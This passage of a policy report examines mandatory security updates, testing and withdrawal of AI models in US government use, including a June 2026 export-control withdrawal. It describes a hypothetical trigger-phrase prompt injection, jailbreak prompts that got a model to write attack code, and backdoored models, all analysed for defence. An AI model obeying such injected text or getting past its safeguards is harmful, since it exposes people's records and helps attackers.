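Software companies accept some of these duties, particularly those that match existing standards. BSA (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, supports a House provision requiring defence contractors to have a policy for receiving vulnerability reports. It also supports the House plan for deploying AI models faster. But it opposes a 72-hour deadline for reporting Chinese-linked components, because contractors must already report cyber incidents under other rules. In separate comments on GSA's clause, BSA asked the government to accept existing cloud security approvals rather than make suppliers prove the same things twice.

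The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was more critical of GSA's first draft. In *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause*, Richards (2026) warned on the Chamber's behalf that terms far from normal commercial practice would make agencies buy special government versions, at higher cost and perhaps with fewer capabilities. Richards objected to audits that used benchmarks the supplier hadn't seen. That objection is understandable from a supplier facing penalties, but a test for backdoors or regressions loses much of its value if the supplier can train its model on the questions.

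GSA says it revised the clause to reduce duplicate duties and make it more workable commercially. The law firm PilieroMazza called the periods of overlapping access in the June draft "far less burdensome" than the earlier terms, and the final clause kept those periods.

Anthropic wants legislation. After the government made it withdraw two models in June, it called for "strong regulation" that applied equally to all leading developers. OpenAI has been more cautious about permanent government controls. When it limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, it said such arrangements shouldn't become the long-term norm, according to the risk analysis company RANE (2026).

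Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI considers companies' voluntary reports insufficient and calls for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious cases and "well-defined government response capabilities". The James Madison Institute prefers voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's AI centre, which needs no new law. These positions mainly concern powerful new models and serious incidents. Few of the parties have commented on rollback drills or protection against old versions, which would probably be less controversial.

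### One flaw on two networks

A made-up case shows how the duties would work together. A benefits agency uses a hosted model for its public website, which receives 200,000 requests a day. An intelligence agency runs a copy of the same weights on a classified network, where analysts make 40,000 requests a day. A researcher discovers that a certain phrase makes the model obey whatever text follows it. Anyone could use the phrase on the website to get at applicants' records, and an enemy could put it in a message that analysts on the classified network will ask the model to summarise.

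The timetable below borrows the three-day deadline from CISA's directive. The other times are assumptions.

| Day | Step | Duties in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The supplier reproduces the flaw, and the clock starts | None yet |
| 1 | The supplier warns both agencies and sends a filter rule; the website cuts the model off from applicants' records | Prompt warning and secrecy |
| 3 | The website has the rule running and has searched its logs for the phrase; the classified network has carried the rule in or moved to its second model | Deadline and testing |
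| 7 | The supplier signs repaired weights; 5% of the website's users get them | Repair and the overlap period for the old version |
| 10 | All the website's users have the repair; the classified network has inspected its copy and starts a trial with 5% of requests | Public repair and protection of the classified network |
| 25 | The classified network finishes its trial and installs the repair everywhere | Speed and confidence in the repair |
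| 26 | The supplier announces the flaw and withdraws the old version from its signed list | Disclosure and protection of copies nobody has found |

Both trials are meant to find new failures in ordinary work. By the rule of three, each needs about 30,000 requests without a failure. The website's 5% group produces that many in three days. The classified network's group takes 15 days, and a single failure would lengthen its trial to about 24 days. Both agencies also have to test the repair against the phrase itself and similar phrases.

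CISA's four questions would give the website a shorter deadline than the classified network, which is the wrong order for national security. The website is exposed, and the attack is easy to automate and reveals all the records, so the agency would get three days. The classified network isn't exposed, and the attack gives only limited control, so the agency would get 60 days or even until the next upgrade. A mandate for AI systems would need a fifth question about how much harm a wrong answer from the system could do.

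Some of the conflicts need explicit exceptions. GSA's overlap period would keep a flawed minor version running for 15 days unless the supplier moved it to an isolated test server. If agencies wanted to return to an earlier version instead, the supplier would have to sign a new list allowing it. A mandate should also let a repair skip any waiting period longer than the repair's deadline, including the government preview of new frontier models.

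The worst conflict is on day 10. If the supplier had published the weights openly, an attacker could compare the old and repaired files and perhaps work out the flaw while the classified network was still testing. The supplier could delay the public repair, but then the website would depend on its filter for two more weeks. Giving the classified network a head start is probably better, as long as the filter and the cut-off records protect the public in the meantime.

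### The June 2026 withdrawal

An emergency in June 2026 did not follow any published timetable. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was for general use, while only a few trusted organisations had access to Mythos 5. Amazon researchers then found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an attack.

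On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including its foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't check every user's nationality at once, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

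The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the order was justified. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's response to the vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but the government has published no technical case against it.

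Customers who had moved work to Fable 5 lost access to the model that evening, though their own systems had not failed. The damage was smaller than it might have been because the models were three days old and customers could return to older ones. A similar order a year after release would have disrupted far more. It would also have bypassed contracts and agencies' own update procedures, since the supplier controlled access to the hosted model.

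Anthropic's repair was a retrained filter, which took a little over two weeks to develop, test and clear with the government. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also caused a regression, because it blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming than before. Anthropic had a tested fallback ready to soften this. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer.

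Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun work on a severity score for jailbreaks. It rates how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A score like this could be used to set deadlines for fixing jailbreaks, which CISA's CVE-based table doesn't provide. It would be less useful for a backdoor that quietly shortens summaries, because the backdoor doesn't help anyone carry out a new kind of attack.

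### Who would control forced updates?

The most political objection to a mandate is that a government that can require updates can decide what goes into them, and a supplier that can force them on customers can change a ministry's tools against its wishes. The June order is good evidence for this objection. The James Madison Institute warns that a regulatory "choke point" built with good intentions will become a tool of political power for a later administration. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* raises a similar worry from the left, describing a hypothetical president who secretly gives one political party early access to a new model and denies it to the other.

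Critics remain concerned about both the order and the government's later framework for new models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary system that acts after release and has no agreed thresholds. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists questions that the system's secrecy leaves open, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

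A mandate could require the supplier to offer a repair and the operator to deal with the risk by a deadline, without giving anyone the power to force installation. The operator could isolate or stop the system instead. An order to withdraw a model would need separate rules. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. It regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of these measures. These safeguards would make abuse easier to challenge, though a two-week shutdown may end before a court acts.

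### Delay, cost and a shared point of failure

Retesting can leave a dangerous flaw open while attackers use it. The PHP emergency lasted days, but the classified network in the example needs more than two weeks to test one repair. If the law punishes officials for skipping a test but not for a slow repair, they will choose the slow repair. An emergency procedure would address most of this objection by letting the operator install a filter, disconnect a tool or switch models at once, and finish testing afterwards. New weights are riskier than these stopgaps because they can cause failures throughout the system, though Anthropic's filter shows that even a narrow repair can have side effects. If no stopgap works, the operator must leave the known flaw open, install an untested repair or stop using the model.

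The cost objection is harder to answer. If checking each new version by hand takes 2,500 hours, a supplier that released ten versions a year would need roughly 14 full-time reviewers, regardless of how many customers it had. OpenAI could easily absorb this cost, but a company of 30 people might leave the market. AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that licensing tends to become a "moat" that protects established companies. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, asked GSA to phase in its clause and reduce burdens that could fall unevenly.

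Losing suppliers matters for security as well as competition, because a ministry needs a second supplier to fall back on. The government could lower the fixed cost of compliance by running shared tests itself and reusing the results across agencies. It could also vary the requirements by how a system is used, in line with section 1513's instruction to weigh security against slower development. A small supplier of office software shouldn't need to provide the same evidence as the maker of a targeting model. Some fixed cost would remain, and a mandate that left the Pentagon with only two suppliers could do more harm than good.

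A mandate could also make failures larger. If every agency must install the same signed file within three days, one stolen key or faulty release could affect all of them almost at once. Prompt installation helped spread the bad SolarWinds and CrowdStrike updates. The deadline should therefore allow staged release, and separate keyholders should have to approve each version. Agencies with critical work should also avoid running the same model everywhere. These measures reduce the danger, but with a shorter deadline, more machines will still install a bad update before anyone has seen it fail.

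### Open-weight models and rules that age

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A mandate on suppliers could therefore burden the companies that still control their models while missing the copies that nobody can recall. The White House framework has this gap. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it leaves out open models, including advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

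For government systems, the duties should fall on whoever installs the model. That organisation can keep the inventory, check the files, test new versions and stop using a flawed one, even if the original developer no longer supports it. Nvidia proposed a similar principle for GSA's clause: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." PSC likewise said it would be unworkable to make contractors pass duties on to open-weight developers. But the installer may not be able to repair a learned flaw, so it would need a paid support contract or a replacement model. Duties on federal operators also would not stop criminals from using an unrepaired copy.

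The last objection is that any detailed rule will soon be out of date. A law written around CVE identifiers would miss most learned flaws, and one that named today's backdoor tests would probably be outdated in two years. The Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors took about five years to complete, which is longer than most models stay in service. Congress could avoid some of this by setting the duties in law and letting agencies revise the deadlines and test methods. GSA moved from a first draft in March 2026 to a final clause in September, so contract clauses can keep up reasonably well. But GSA can also easily rescind the clause until it completes formal rulemaking.
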